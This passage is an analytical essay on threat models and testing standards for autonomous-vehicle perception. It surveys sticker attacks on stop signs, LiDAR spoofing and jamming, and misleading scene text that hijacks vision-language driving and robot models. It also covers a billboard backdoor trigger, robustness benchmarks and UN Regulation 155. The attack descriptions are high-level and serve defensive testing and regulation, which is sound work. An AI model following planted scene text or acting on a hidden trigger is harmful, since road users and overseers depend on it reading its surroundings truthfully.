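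Memory also helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because the car has to detect the false sign only once to keep it in memory. When Wang and colleagues modelled this mathematically, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even for a white-box attacker, while false-sign attacks became easier. They did not test false signs on the four cars. A standard that focused on hidden stop signs, as the literature does, might therefore neglect false signs, which are the easier attack.

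The paper estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because the estimate counts all the sales of five brands, while the tests covered one model from each of four.

One response to stickers is to add a sensor that ink doesn't affect, such as LiDAR. It measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and represents the surroundings as a cloud of points. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, consider these point clouds less susceptible to attack than images, though not immune. An attacker can change an object's shape instead of its colour. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an experiment in which a specially shaped object on a car's roof hid the whole car from a LiDAR detector 80% of the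 time.

Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked models that merge several sensors into a view of the road from above. Models using both camera and LiDAR resisted only a little, and attacks often carried over from one model to another. In one simulated scenario, the system failed to detect a car and a collision followed. The work was done in simulation and started from white-box methods, so it gives good reason to doubt that two sensors are enough but is weak evidence about what an outsider could do on a road.

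### Text in the scene

Newer driving systems may give an attacker an easier option. Researchers have built some of them, such as DriveVLM and DriveGPT4, on vision-language models, which take in images and text together and can describe a scene or follow instructions about it. Because such a model can read a temporary roadworks notice, it can also read a misleading placard.

*SCAM* (2025) is a collection of photographs of objects with a misleading word placed nearby, such as the word "taxi" beside a clock. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that these words reduced accuracy by 26% on average across 99 models. An attacker can do this with a pen and without knowing anything about the model. Vision-language models with larger language components were less susceptible, so the weakness may shrink as models grow, although a vehicle can only run a model of limited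 size.

Other work studies attacks on a system's actions as well as its answers. *Not What You Asked For* also describes SceneTAP, which composes text to suit its surroundings and misled leading models in physical environments. *CHAI* (2025) studies text in a scene that takes over the commands of a robot or vehicle. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that delays a robot by making its model reason for too long, and in a moving vehicle such a delay can be as bad as a wrong answer.

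None of the figures above comes from a production car on a road. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) examines how font size, rotation, blur and contrast affect text attacks, and notes that some models are substantially more vulnerable than others. All four factors change as a vehicle approaches, so a 26% drop on still photographs can't serve as an estimate for the shuttle.

Even so, text attacks expose a gap in the threat model from the junction. Both attackers there needed access to the face of the stop sign and had to leave it readable to a person. Someone holding a placard on the pavement can leave the sign readable without touching it. A human driver would read the placard and still stop. If the shuttle used a vision-language model, its manufacturer would have to extend the threat model to anything the camera can read, not just the sign.

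### Equipment aimed at a sensor

An attacker with the right equipment can send false signals to the sensor without altering the surroundings. In LiDAR spoofing, the attacker fires laser pulses that the sensor mistakes for reflections of its own pulses. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) applied this to the perception software of Baidu's driving system, Apollo. The attack could place a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle, with no physical contact. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports a claimed success rate of 75% and adds that the machine-learning stage made the attack difficult, because false points alone did not necessarily look like an object. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) then presented a black-box attack.

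Attacking a moving vehicle is harder than attacking a stationary one. The attacker has to aim precisely, match the timing of the sensor's scan and sustain the attack, as *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) explains. The attack is also more complex because the false signal has to follow the vehicle's motion in real time, according to *Navigating Threats* (2024). *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, finds that removing an object from the LiDAR's view leads to a collision only if the attacker keeps up the interference on a moving target at close range and the vehicle trusts its LiDAR more than its other sensors.

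An attacker who only wants to blind the sensor has an easier task. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes firing pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, which turns the point cloud into near-random noise. It cites earlier research in which vehicles with existing countermeasures still failed to detect pedestrians. However, *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* points out that jamming can usually be detected from an abrupt change in point density, and that its effect ends when the interference does. The shuttle could notice the attack and stop. That would protect the cyclist at the junction, but an attacker who wanted to strand a shuttle full of patients would have succeeded.

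Recent work has attacked how vehicles estimate their own position. Many do this by matching LiDAR scans to one another or to a map. A car usually has less than a metre between its side and the lane marking, so even a modest position error matters. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world spoofing attack on how a LiDAR-equipped robot estimates its position during long-distance travel. Earlier attacks often failed in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets, because the genuine points outweighed the false ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) greatly improved the success rate in urban areas and indoors by using false points that move over time.

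Nagata and colleagues also found a defence that uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without sensing the vehicle's surroundings. They compared the position from the LiDAR with the movement these sensors recorded, and this check detected the spoofing, including their own new attack. A manufacturer that uses such a check therefore has a good argument that its vehicles can detect this attack. Other manufacturers will find it hard to call the defence impractical, because most vehicles already carry inertial sensors.

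Spoofing can be cheap, but the skill and position it requires are harder to come by than the money. The 2020 survey mentions an early low-cost attack, from 2015, that relayed a LiDAR's own pulses. The attacker has to stand within sight of the vehicle with equipment that works on that model of sensor and keep it on target, which is much riskier than putting up a sticker the night before.

### Access to software or training data

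*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* studies malware that is hidden in the LiDAR and switched on by a remote signal. The attacker doesn't have to track a moving vehicle but must first get the malware into the sensor, for example through a supplier. A threat model that includes this attack must specify how the attacker got in.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on the model from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system on sale to the public. The attacks directly altered the area of recorded video showing the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, the strongest attack produced an average error of 34.45 metres in the estimated distance, compared with 0.30 metres for random noise. At 20 to 40 metres, the strongest attack's error fell to 8.43 metres, probably because the altered area filled less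 of the image.

Chen and colleagues changed pixels in recorded video, which a person at the roadside can't do. On a real vehicle, an attacker would have to alter the camera's data before it reached the model. The model also wasn't controlling a car, so the experiment can't show whether the car would have hit anything. It does show that random disturbances are a poor substitute for an attacker, since the model that handled noise well failed badly against a deliberate change.

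In their stop-sign test, which used a different detector, random noise did more damage than the attack that had most affected the distance estimate. The detector found 63% of the stop signs under random noise and 89% under that attack. An attack that is strongest against one task may be weak against another, so a standard can't just name the "strongest" algorithm.

The simple defences also had drawbacks. Randomly resizing or padding the image cut the strongest attack's distance error at close range from 34.45 metres to about 5 metres. But for cars 60 to 80 metres away, it raised the error from 8.49 metres to more than 20 metres. A manufacturer that reported only the close-range result would make the defence look more effective than it is.

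There is much less evidence on attacks through training data. Shen and colleagues list one backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with training so that the model misbehaves when it sees a particular trigger. The trigger was on a roadside billboard, and the target was an end-to-end model, which goes from images to driving decisions in a single network. In 2022 they regarded such designs as demonstrations, whereas Chen and colleagues describe OpenPilot's model as an end-to-end model already in use. A backdoor attack requires someone to reach the training process once, after which anyone who knows the trigger needs only a place to display it.

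### Automated and human drivers under attack

The UN rules compare an ADS with a competent human driver. *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) compares human and automated drivers under attack, covering how easy each is to attack, how quickly each responds and recovers, and how well each adapts. It assumes an attacker who has no access to the model or its training data and who has difficulty manipulating sensors.

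Marchiori and colleagues argue that more automation gives an attacker more to disrupt, but they expect highly automated vehicles to recover faster because such vehicles have to cope without a person. They conclude that these vehicles can keep their safety advantage if manufacturers keep attackers away from the model and its data. They reached these views by reasoning and ran no experiment with human or automated drivers.

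LiDAR spoofing requires no physical access to the vehicle or its sensor hardware, so they seem too optimistic in treating the need for such access as a great barrier to manipulating sensor data. In later experiments, the two successful stop-sign designs and the text attacks required no knowledge of the target model, which weakens the idea that keeping the model secret is enough.

Later experiments have still measured only how the machine performs under attack, not how a human driver would. For some attacks the human result hardly needs measuring, because people can read a stop sign with stickers on it and don't see by LiDAR. But an attacker with a bright lamp can dazzle a human driver, while a LiDAR may keep working. Whether an ADS outperforms a human "under attack" therefore depends on which attacks are included, so that claim needs a threat model as much as any other.

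### Would anyone bother?

Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, raise careful doubts about the realism of such attacks in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*. Working as a cybersecurity analyst might, they tried to use GRAPHITE, a published attack that computes a patch to make a model mistake one traffic sign for another. They assumed white-box knowledge of the model. The published code had technical faults and the GRAPHITE paper omitted settings, so they wrote their own version.

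Hamon and Junklewitz came close to the published result under the original conditions, with a success rate of 75.37% compared with the published 77.53%. Those conditions are the same simulated changes in lighting and viewpoint that the attack uses to design the patch. When they tested the attack on different changes, the rate fell to 54.97%. When they combined several, such as a shift in perspective and a slight error in placing the patch, it fell to between 7% and 18%.

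They also printed patches on ordinary paper and stuck them to a real European stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting made little difference, but a small change in the camera's angle could decide whether the attack worked. Despite their expertise, they could not set up a reliable process for making robust patches in the time they had. They concluded that such attacks would take significant resources and knowledge on a real road, so an analyst should currently rate the threat lower.

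That conclusion is fair for an attacker starting from scratch. But much of the effort went into repairing code and working out missing settings, and the next attacker could skip that work if a working version became public. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild the attacks they tested, yet two of their designs still worked. A manufacturer could cite the Joint Research Centre's difficulties to support a low rating for its own camera, but it would still have to test the camera.

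Another objection is that a criminal would choose a simpler attack. Hamon and Junklewitz note that random changes to a sign might have a similar effect. Vassilev and colleagues recount a phishing study, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, that found crude edits. The title refers to the calculations that white-box methods use to find the most damaging change. The crude edits are a good reason to test more than mathematically optimised stickers, but they don't justify skipping testing altogether, because a camera that fails when somebody uses black tape is more vulnerable than one that fails only against an expert.

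Grosse and Alahi's call for more realistic evaluations favors neither side of this dispute, because laboratory success rates can overstate how well an attack works, as GRAPHITE's did, or understate it, as the published rate did for one of the two successful stop-sign designs.

### Incidents on public roads

Researchers carried out all the attacks in this section. None was a malicious use of an adversarial input against a vehicle on a public road. This doesn't show that no such attack has occurred, because the researchers were measuring attacks rather than collecting reports of incidents.

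Such a case would also be easy to miss. If a sticker made the shuttle overlook a stop sign, the log might contain no record of the sign, just as it would after an ordinary error. Someone would have to go back to the junction to look for the sticker, which might be gone by then. A placard or a laser leaves even less evidence. Researchers found the phishing attackers because they could inspect the cases the detector was uncertain about. Operators could find attacks in the same way if they kept the camera images from every missed sign. Until they do, a lack of reported attacks will be weak evidence that nobody is trying.

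### From experiments to a threat model

A standard could draw on the experiments to decide what access and equipment an attacker plausibly has.

| Access | Equipment | Most realistic success | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The face of a road sign | Public models and a printer | A production car missed a stop sign | Designs seldom work on other cars or signs |
| Any surface the camera can see | Pen or printer | Text misled vision-language models in physical scenes | Models differ, and text may be small or at an angle |
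| A line of sight to the LiDAR | Laser equipment and the skill to aim it | A moving robot lost its position | Aim, timing and checks against other sensors |
| The vehicle's software or image data | A way into the system | A driver-assistance model misjudged distances in recorded video | The attacker has to get in first |

The first of these would be a reasonable minimum for the shuttle, because anyone can reach a public sign and the methods are published. The tests by Wang and colleagues give some basis for choosing the number of attempts. Two of their six stop-sign designs fooled one car, so an attacker trying all six in any order would succeed against it by the fifth attempt. All six would fail against the other car. The twenty attempts imagined earlier would be ample for the first car, but repeating the same six designs would reveal little more about the second. A standard would therefore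 do better to require several different designs than many repetitions of one.

Laser equipment is plausible too, but a standard would have to specify the conditions of the attack, including the distance, the vehicle's speed and how long the attacker can keep the laser on target. A threat model should include access to software only if it explains how the attacker obtained it. It is sensible to assume attacks using text against any vehicle whose model can read, although their success rate on a particular vehicle is still unknown.

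The experiments don't measure how often anyone will attack. A success rate of 100% in three runs applies only once somebody has put up the sticker. Hamon and Junklewitz call the likelihood of attack hard to estimate and find no empirical backing for existing accounts of attackers' motives and costs. They add that the analysis would change substantially if one attack could reach a whole fleet, since the rewards would be greater. A record of past incidents would help, but a decade without attacks on driver-assistance cars may not predict what would happen in a city full of driverless ones. Standards bodies that waited for a reliable estimate of attack frequency before setting a default would probably not set one until after attacks had begun.

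## Turning an assumed attacker into a test with a pass mark

To test the shuttle against "a stranger with a printer", an engineer needs to know which altered signs the attacker may use, how often the camera may misread them and what the shuttle must do when that happens. Machine-learning researchers have shared a default set of alterations for years. This made their results comparable, but the set describes an attacker who is unlikely to appear on real roads.

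### Every change the attacker may make

Let x be a camera image, y its correct label and f the classifier. The perturbation set S(x) contains every altered version of x that the attacker may produce. The classifier is robust at x if

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) informally describes S(x) as the set of images that count as equivalent to x. The attacker searches this set for the image that does the most damage. If the classifier gets even one image in the set wrong, the claim of robustness fails.

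Researchers most often use a norm ball:

S(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}

Here δ lists the change to each colour value in the image, ε is the attacker's budget and p determines how the change is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may change every value by up to ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones.

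A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images on which it is robust. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) explains that computing this exactly is generally infeasible, so engineers calculate upper and lower bounds. If attacks defeat 40 of 100 images, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack might lower that bound. If a mathematical proof shows that the classifier is robust on 30 of the images, robust accuracy is at least 30%. A manufacturer that runs some attacks and reports the surviving 60% as its camera's robustness is reporting the highest value consistent with the test results.

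A set for the sticker has to describe a scene. One way to write it is

S(x) = {R(m, q, v) : area(m) ≤ A, q is printable, v is in V}

where m is the part of the sign that the sticker covers, q is the printed pattern, v stands for the distance, angle and light, and R is the image that the camera records. A standard would have to fix the largest area A and the range of conditions V, perhaps 5 to 40 metres, 30 degrees to either side, by day and by night. It would also need a check that a person can still read the sign, which a limit on area alone can't guarantee.

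The attacker chooses m and q but has little control over v, which changes as the shuttle approaches. If the standard required a correct answer under every condition in V, a single misread frame at 40 metres would fail the shuttle, even though a sticker does harm only if it works for much of the approach.

Wong and Kolter point out that real-world attacks, such as graffiti on traffic signs, can be virtually impossible to write down as equations. They propose learning the perturbation set from pairs of original and altered images. A generative model learns to turn each original into its altered version, and the set consists of the images it can produce when its settings stay within a bounded range. They applied this to photographs of the same scenes under different lighting. The shuttle's manufacturer could do the same with clean and defaced signs, but the resulting set would reflect the graffiti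 it had photographed, and an attacker could paint something else.

### What a shared default achieved

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for image classifiers that face a white-box attacker. When Croce and colleagues built it, more than 3,000 papers on adversarial inputs had appeared, and readers often couldn't tell which defences worked. The leaderboard fixes how much the attacker may change each image. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, the L∞ attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the limit is 4 steps. A separate L2 track allows a total change of 0.5 on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Croce and colleagues ran the same four attacks, known together as AutoAttack, on every model instead of relying on its developers' reported results.

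Researchers could then see progress. The leading CIFAR-10 entry from March 2021 had a robust accuracy of about 67%. Of the 186 leaderboard models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed, the best on the same track reached about 75%. Because the images, the budget and the attacks stayed the same, the eight-point gain reflects better models rather than an easier test. Nobody can compare two manufacturers this way if each chose its own stickers.

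Bunzel also used the shared set to compare the accuracy of robust and ordinary models on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the robust models averaged 73% on unaltered images, 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same architecture, and 47% under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 5.9 points below the best ordinary one on unaltered images. Developers seldom report this loss of accuracy, which would cause a shuttle to misread more unaltered signs.

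### A toy problem or a useful measure

The small-change default was widespread before RobustBench. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty papers on defences that followed it, many citing security as their motivation. They looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make changes too small to notice, and found no compelling example. Spammers, for example, write their messages from scratch, and people who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture because their viewers don't mind.

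The stop sign was the most common motivating example, and Gilmer and colleagues thought it a poor one. They argued that an attacker at a junction can use stickers of any size, put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and that a vehicle has to cope with missing signs anyway because some blow over in the wind. The point about wind matters for the shuttle, since a stored list of stops along its route would help with both fallen signs and stickered ones. The comparison with knocking the sign down is less convincing because, as with sawing it off, people notice a missing sign sooner than a stickered one.

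Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether robustness to small changes protects against other kinds of attack. The strongest known defence for recognising handwritten digits had withstood many attacks that kept within the L∞ limit on changes to each pixel. When the attacker could alter the background while leaving the digit readable, its accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a single line across the image at a random position was also effective. Much like the persistent attacker's method at the junction, it required no knowledge of the model, only repeated tries, with a median of six.

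In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that small-change sets are highly limited and don't match real threats. They defend them as useful because a precise set lets others prove a claim wrong. They add that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this paper and the one by Gilmer and colleagues, had helped introduce the small-change measure as a toy problem, hoping its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that it didn't, because the best solutions optimised the measure itself.

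Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call even the toy problem largely unsolved after a decade of research. In the best result on CIFAR-10, changes of 8 steps still defeat the model on a quarter of the images, which supports their view. They nevertheless regard robustness to small changes as a meaningful necessary condition, and they find research on language models worse off without an equivalent. Attackers of language models may enter any text, which makes it hard to compare two defences. Some of the same difficulty would arise for a shuttle whose model reads placards.

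Passing a small-change test is no evidence that a camera can withstand stickers. Failing one is a warning, but a weaker one than Carlini and colleagues suggest if the assumed attacker is an outsider. The test assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and a model that fails it may still recognise a sign covered in stickers computed on other models.

### A certificate and a sticker

Attacks can show that a classifier fails but can't prove that it doesn't, so engineers can use randomised smoothing for that. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the classifications stay the same.

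Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change the vote can survive. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, then no change with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The proof considers the least favourable classifier consistent with the observed votes. With two classes, a change of size ‖δ‖ reduces that classifier's top probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

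Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "stop sign". The runner-up label can then have at most 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. A sticker that covers 5% of them changes about 7,526. If it changes each by 0.5, its norm is

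√(7,526 × 0.5²) ≈ 43.4

which is 37 times the certified radius. The table compares it with other changes to the same image.

| Change | L2 norm | Within the certified 1.16? |
|---|---|---|
| Five colour values by 0.5 each | 1.12 | Yes |
| Every value by 0.002 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Every value by 4/255, the ImageNet limit in RobustBench | 6.1 | No |
| A sticker on 5% of the values, by 0.5 each | 43.4 | No |

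The certificate therefore covers large changes to fewer than two pixels, or invisible changes to the whole image. It doesn't cover the sticker, or even every change that the leaderboard's attacker is allowed to make. Adding more noise wouldn't solve this, because certifying a norm of 43.4 with the same vote would require a σ of almost 19, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, and no sign would be visible through that much noise.

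Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any change beyond the radius, some classifier with the same votes would give a different answer. The shuttle's classifier may not be that one, so the manufacturer would have to test the sticker to find out whether it works. The smoothing needed for a certificate also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 1.0 had certified answers for only 37% of images, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 57%.

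Researchers have also tried to certify robustness over perturbation sets of other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants of smoothing that allow larger changes in some directions than in others. Wong and Kolter used their learned sets to train models with certified robustness to changes in lighting. A certificate is relevant only to the extent that its set represents the changes the system could face, so an authority should check the set before considering the certified percentage.

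International standards on the robustness of neural networks leave that choice open. The ISO/IEC 24029 series began in 2021 with a technical report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. Its second part, from 2023, gives a methodology for using formal methods, which include mathematical proofs of robustness. Both documents describe how to assess a network in any industry, so they don't specify an attacker for driving. The shuttle's manufacturer could follow the second part carefully and still prove robustness only to changes of a few pixels.

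### From a misread frame to a missed stop

Everything so far concerns one image, but a vehicle acts on the many images its camera takes during an approach. The shuttle may still stop for a sign its detector has lost, because tracking software may retain the earlier detections or a map may contain the sign. If it fails to stop, the junction may be empty. Because of tracking, the simulated vehicle in Shen and colleagues' tests usually stopped even after its detector had lost the sign.

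The error rate per frame is a poor guide to whether a vehicle loses track of a sign, because that also depends on how errors are correlated between frames. Suppose a sticker causes a sign to be missed in 90% of frames, and the tracking software drops a sign after 15 misses in a row. If misses in different frames are independent, the probability of missing a given 15 frames is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. If the sticker works either throughout the approach or not at all, the probability is 90%. Real misses are probably closer to the second case, because neighbouring frames show the same sticker from almost the same place in the same light.

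The length of the approach also matters. Even with independent errors, the probability of at least one run of 15 misses in 30 frames is about 51%. So a laboratory that reports only "90% of frames" could be describing a sticker that usually fails against this shuttle or one that nearly always works. A test has to record whole approaches and whether the vehicle stopped on each one.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates model-level failures, such as a wrong label, from system-level failures, in which the vehicle violates its functional or safety requirements. It describes a study of attacks that hide objects from a vehicle. Many of these attacks had no effect on the driving, largely because their designers had ignored physical properties such as braking limits and sensor position. An attack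 called SysAdv, which took these properties into account, raised the success rate by roughly 70%, so a vehicle's physics protects it less against attackers who plan for it.

A vehicle can also crash without misreading any sign. SlowTrack, another attack in the review, fills the camera's view with false detections until the software takes too long to process them, and it caused crashes in 95% of cases. A test that checked only whether the camera labelled the stop sign correctly might miss this attack.

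Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues started their review with 9,748 papers and kept 21. They discarded papers that measured only a model's predictions, along with some that ran attacks on vehicles but reported no system-level failure. The remaining studies are useful for learning how an error leads to a crash, but they can't be used to estimate how often errors cause no system-level failure. Most of the 21 studies used simulators and white-box knowledge of the model.

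Testing whole vehicles is slow, so engineers can't drive a shuttle past ten thousand stickers. They can use model tests and simulation to find the stickers most likely to succeed, then print those and put them up on a test track. The pass mark should apply to what the shuttle does on the track.

### Attacks built for the defence

The engineers' choice of stickers matters more than the number they print, because random testing seldom finds the rare pattern that an attacker would look for. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion.

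Published attacks aren't enough, because their designers tuned them against earlier defences. White-box attacks usually follow the model's gradient, which indicates how to change the image to increase the error. A defence can flatten or scramble the gradient so that the attack fails, even though the damaging images remain in S(x) and a different search could still find them. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence in order to defeat it, and consider tests without such attacks to be of very limited use.

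An adaptive attack on the shuttle depends on how the shuttle is protected. If the software stores every sign it has detected, the test team should design stickers that work from the moment the sign comes into view. If the software detects stickers and ignores the area they cover, the team should try patterns that resemble dirt. Reusing the six designs from the tests on production cars would show only that the shuttle resists attacks used on other cars.

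Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret if the secret is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. The parameters of the shuttle's neural network are poor candidates because training a new network takes time and the new one may be vulnerable to the same sticker. This gives further reason to doubt a risk assessment that gives an attack 7 points for needing confidential knowledge of the camera.

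Adaptive testing is hard to standardise because the result depends on the skill of the people who design the attack. The RobustBench leaderboard avoids part of this problem by excluding models that its standard attacks can't assess reliably, including any that make random choices, as randomised smoothing does. An approval authority can't exclude a shuttle because its defence is hard to test, but it could copy how RobustBench tests the models it accepts. Every model faces AutoAttack as a minimum test, which flags results that look unreliable. Outside researchers can then submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard records the model's lowest accuracy under any attack.

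An authority can also look for a sign of a weak test that Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion. A stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can, so a shuttle should never do better against the stronger one. If the manufacturer reports that white-box stickers fooled the camera less often than black-box stickers, the white-box attack was probably badly made.

### A pass mark when nobody knows the attack rate

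Safety engineers usually derive a pass mark from how often something may go wrong. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examine how ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, does this. They break the probability of harm into a chain. For a single cause, it is

P(harm) = P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

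T is the condition that triggers the problem, B the vehicle's dangerous behaviour, E the hazardous event and H the injury. Putze and colleagues have accidental triggers in mind, such as ice falling from a lorry. At the shuttle's junction, T would be snow on the sign, B the failure to stop, E a cyclist crossing at that moment and H the cyclist's injury in the collision.

The manufacturer can estimate P(T) for snow but not for a sticker. Suppose the acceptance criterion is one injury in ten million passes through the junction. If the shuttle encounters an altered sign on one pass in 100,000, the rest of the chain can lead to injury in at most 1% of those encounters. If it encounters one on one pass in 1,000, the limit falls to 0.01%. If the manufacturer assumes one altered sign in a hundred million passes, the shuttle meets the criterion even if it hits a cyclist every time it encounters one.

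Better records of past attacks would only partly help, because P(T) depends on the rest of the chain. Few people will bother with a sticker that doesn't work, but one that works on every shuttle of the same type may spread. The attacker can also choose a busy hour, when a cyclist is more likely to be crossing.

An acceptance criterion for attacks should therefore assume that the attacker is present and limit P(B | T). For example, it could allow the shuttle to fail to stop in at most 1% of approaches to an altered sign from the permitted set. The criterion does not include an estimate of how many attacks will happen. Whoever decides that 1% is tolerable will still rely on an unstated view of how common attacks are, but that view will be the same for every manufacturer, and anyone can dispute it.

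The pass criterion determines how many runs the test needs. In an example that Putze and colleagues discuss, ISO 21448 gives the required failure-free test effort as −ln(1 − α)/r, where r is the tolerable failure rate and α the desired confidence. For a rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this is about 300 approaches. The tests on production cars gave each design three approaches. Even if all three are free of failures, the failure rate could be as high as 63% at the same confidence.

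Those 300 approaches all have to use the same sticker design, and the car's result has to be its score against the most effective design. The car fooled by two of six designs recognised the sign in 12 of its 18 runs. It would score 67% on average, but an attacker who knows which design works would succeed every time.

If the criterion covered only attacks, a shuttle that stopped at every red object would pass. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended model made more errors than an undefended one on ordinary images and fewer under attack. The defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Bunzel's figures give a similar threshold, about 7%, for the most robust CIFAR-10 model, if the best ordinary model fails on every attacked image. Nothing suggests that anyone has altered 7% of road signs. The threshold doesn't transfer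 directly to driving, because some errors on the road are more serious than others, but a manufacturer that trained its camera only for the attack test could easily make the shuttle more dangerous when there is no attack. The shuttle would therefore also have to meet its usual criterion for unaltered signs, using the same software with the defence switched on.

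## What UN vehicle regulations fix and what approval authorities judge

Running three hundred approaches to the most effective sticker would take the shuttle's manufacturer time and money, so it matters whether an approval authority can require them. The authority works from UN Regulation No. 155, which covers cybersecurity, and the newer UN and EU rules on automated driving, which cover how safely the vehicle drives. An altered stop sign is relevant to both but doesn't clearly fall under either.

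### What the authority checks

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a manufacturer to have two documents. One is a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, rate and treat risks throughout a vehicle's life. The other is an approval for the vehicle type. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that this work differs greatly from conventional approval because it consists of auditing the management system and interviewing the people involved.

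The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment for the vehicle type, and would normally use a TARA to do this. It must consider every threat in Part A of the regulation's Annex 5, "as well as any other relevant risk". It must then protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies and test whether the protection works.

The authority, or a test organisation acting for it, reads the risk assessment, the test results and the descriptions of the defences. It then tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. It tests by sampling, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer's assessment rates as high.

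Because the authority tests only a sample, the manufacturer's risk scores also influence what it tests. The two analysts who scored the sticker attack arrived at risks of 4 and 3 for the same camera. The authority is more likely to test the sticker if it receives the analysis with the higher score. If it receives the other, and the company has accepted the risk and written a claim, the vehicle has no measure against stickers to test. The regulation doesn't confine sampling to high risks, so an examiner can still choose the sticker, but only an examiner who already suspects the score is wrong would do so.

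The authority has no discretion once it finds certain faults. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer:

- did not perform the exhaustive risk assessment, which includes failing to consider any of the Annex 5 threats
- did not protect the vehicle against the risks in its own assessment, or left out proportionate mitigations
- did not do "appropriate and sufficient" testing before approval
- did not supply enough information for the authority to assess the vehicle's cybersecurity

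These powers are strong, but they depend on words that two authorities could read differently. One might accept three runs past a single sticker as sufficient testing, while another might ask for hundreds. The duty to protect the vehicle also covers only risks the manufacturer has identified. If the manufacturer's assessment omits the sticker, the authority has to show that the assessment was incomplete before it can ask for a defence.

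### The threats in Annex 5

Part A of Annex 5, described there as "the baseline for threats, vulnerabilities and attack methods", has 67 numbered examples in seven groups, most of them about servers, communication channels, software updates, stored data and encryption. Part B lists mitigations for the vehicle, and Part C lists mitigations for systems outside it, such as the manufacturer's servers.

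None of the 67 examples mentions a road sign, machine learning or an adversarial input. The table matches the closest examples with attacks that researchers have carried out or proposed.

| Attack | Closest example in Annex 5 | Fit | Mitigation listed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | 32.1, manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Doubtful | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
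| Misleading placard | 6.1, accepting information from an untrusted source | Doubtful, since it concerns communication channels | Verify that messages are authentic and intact |
| Laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR | 16.3, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Good | Security controls on systems with remote access |
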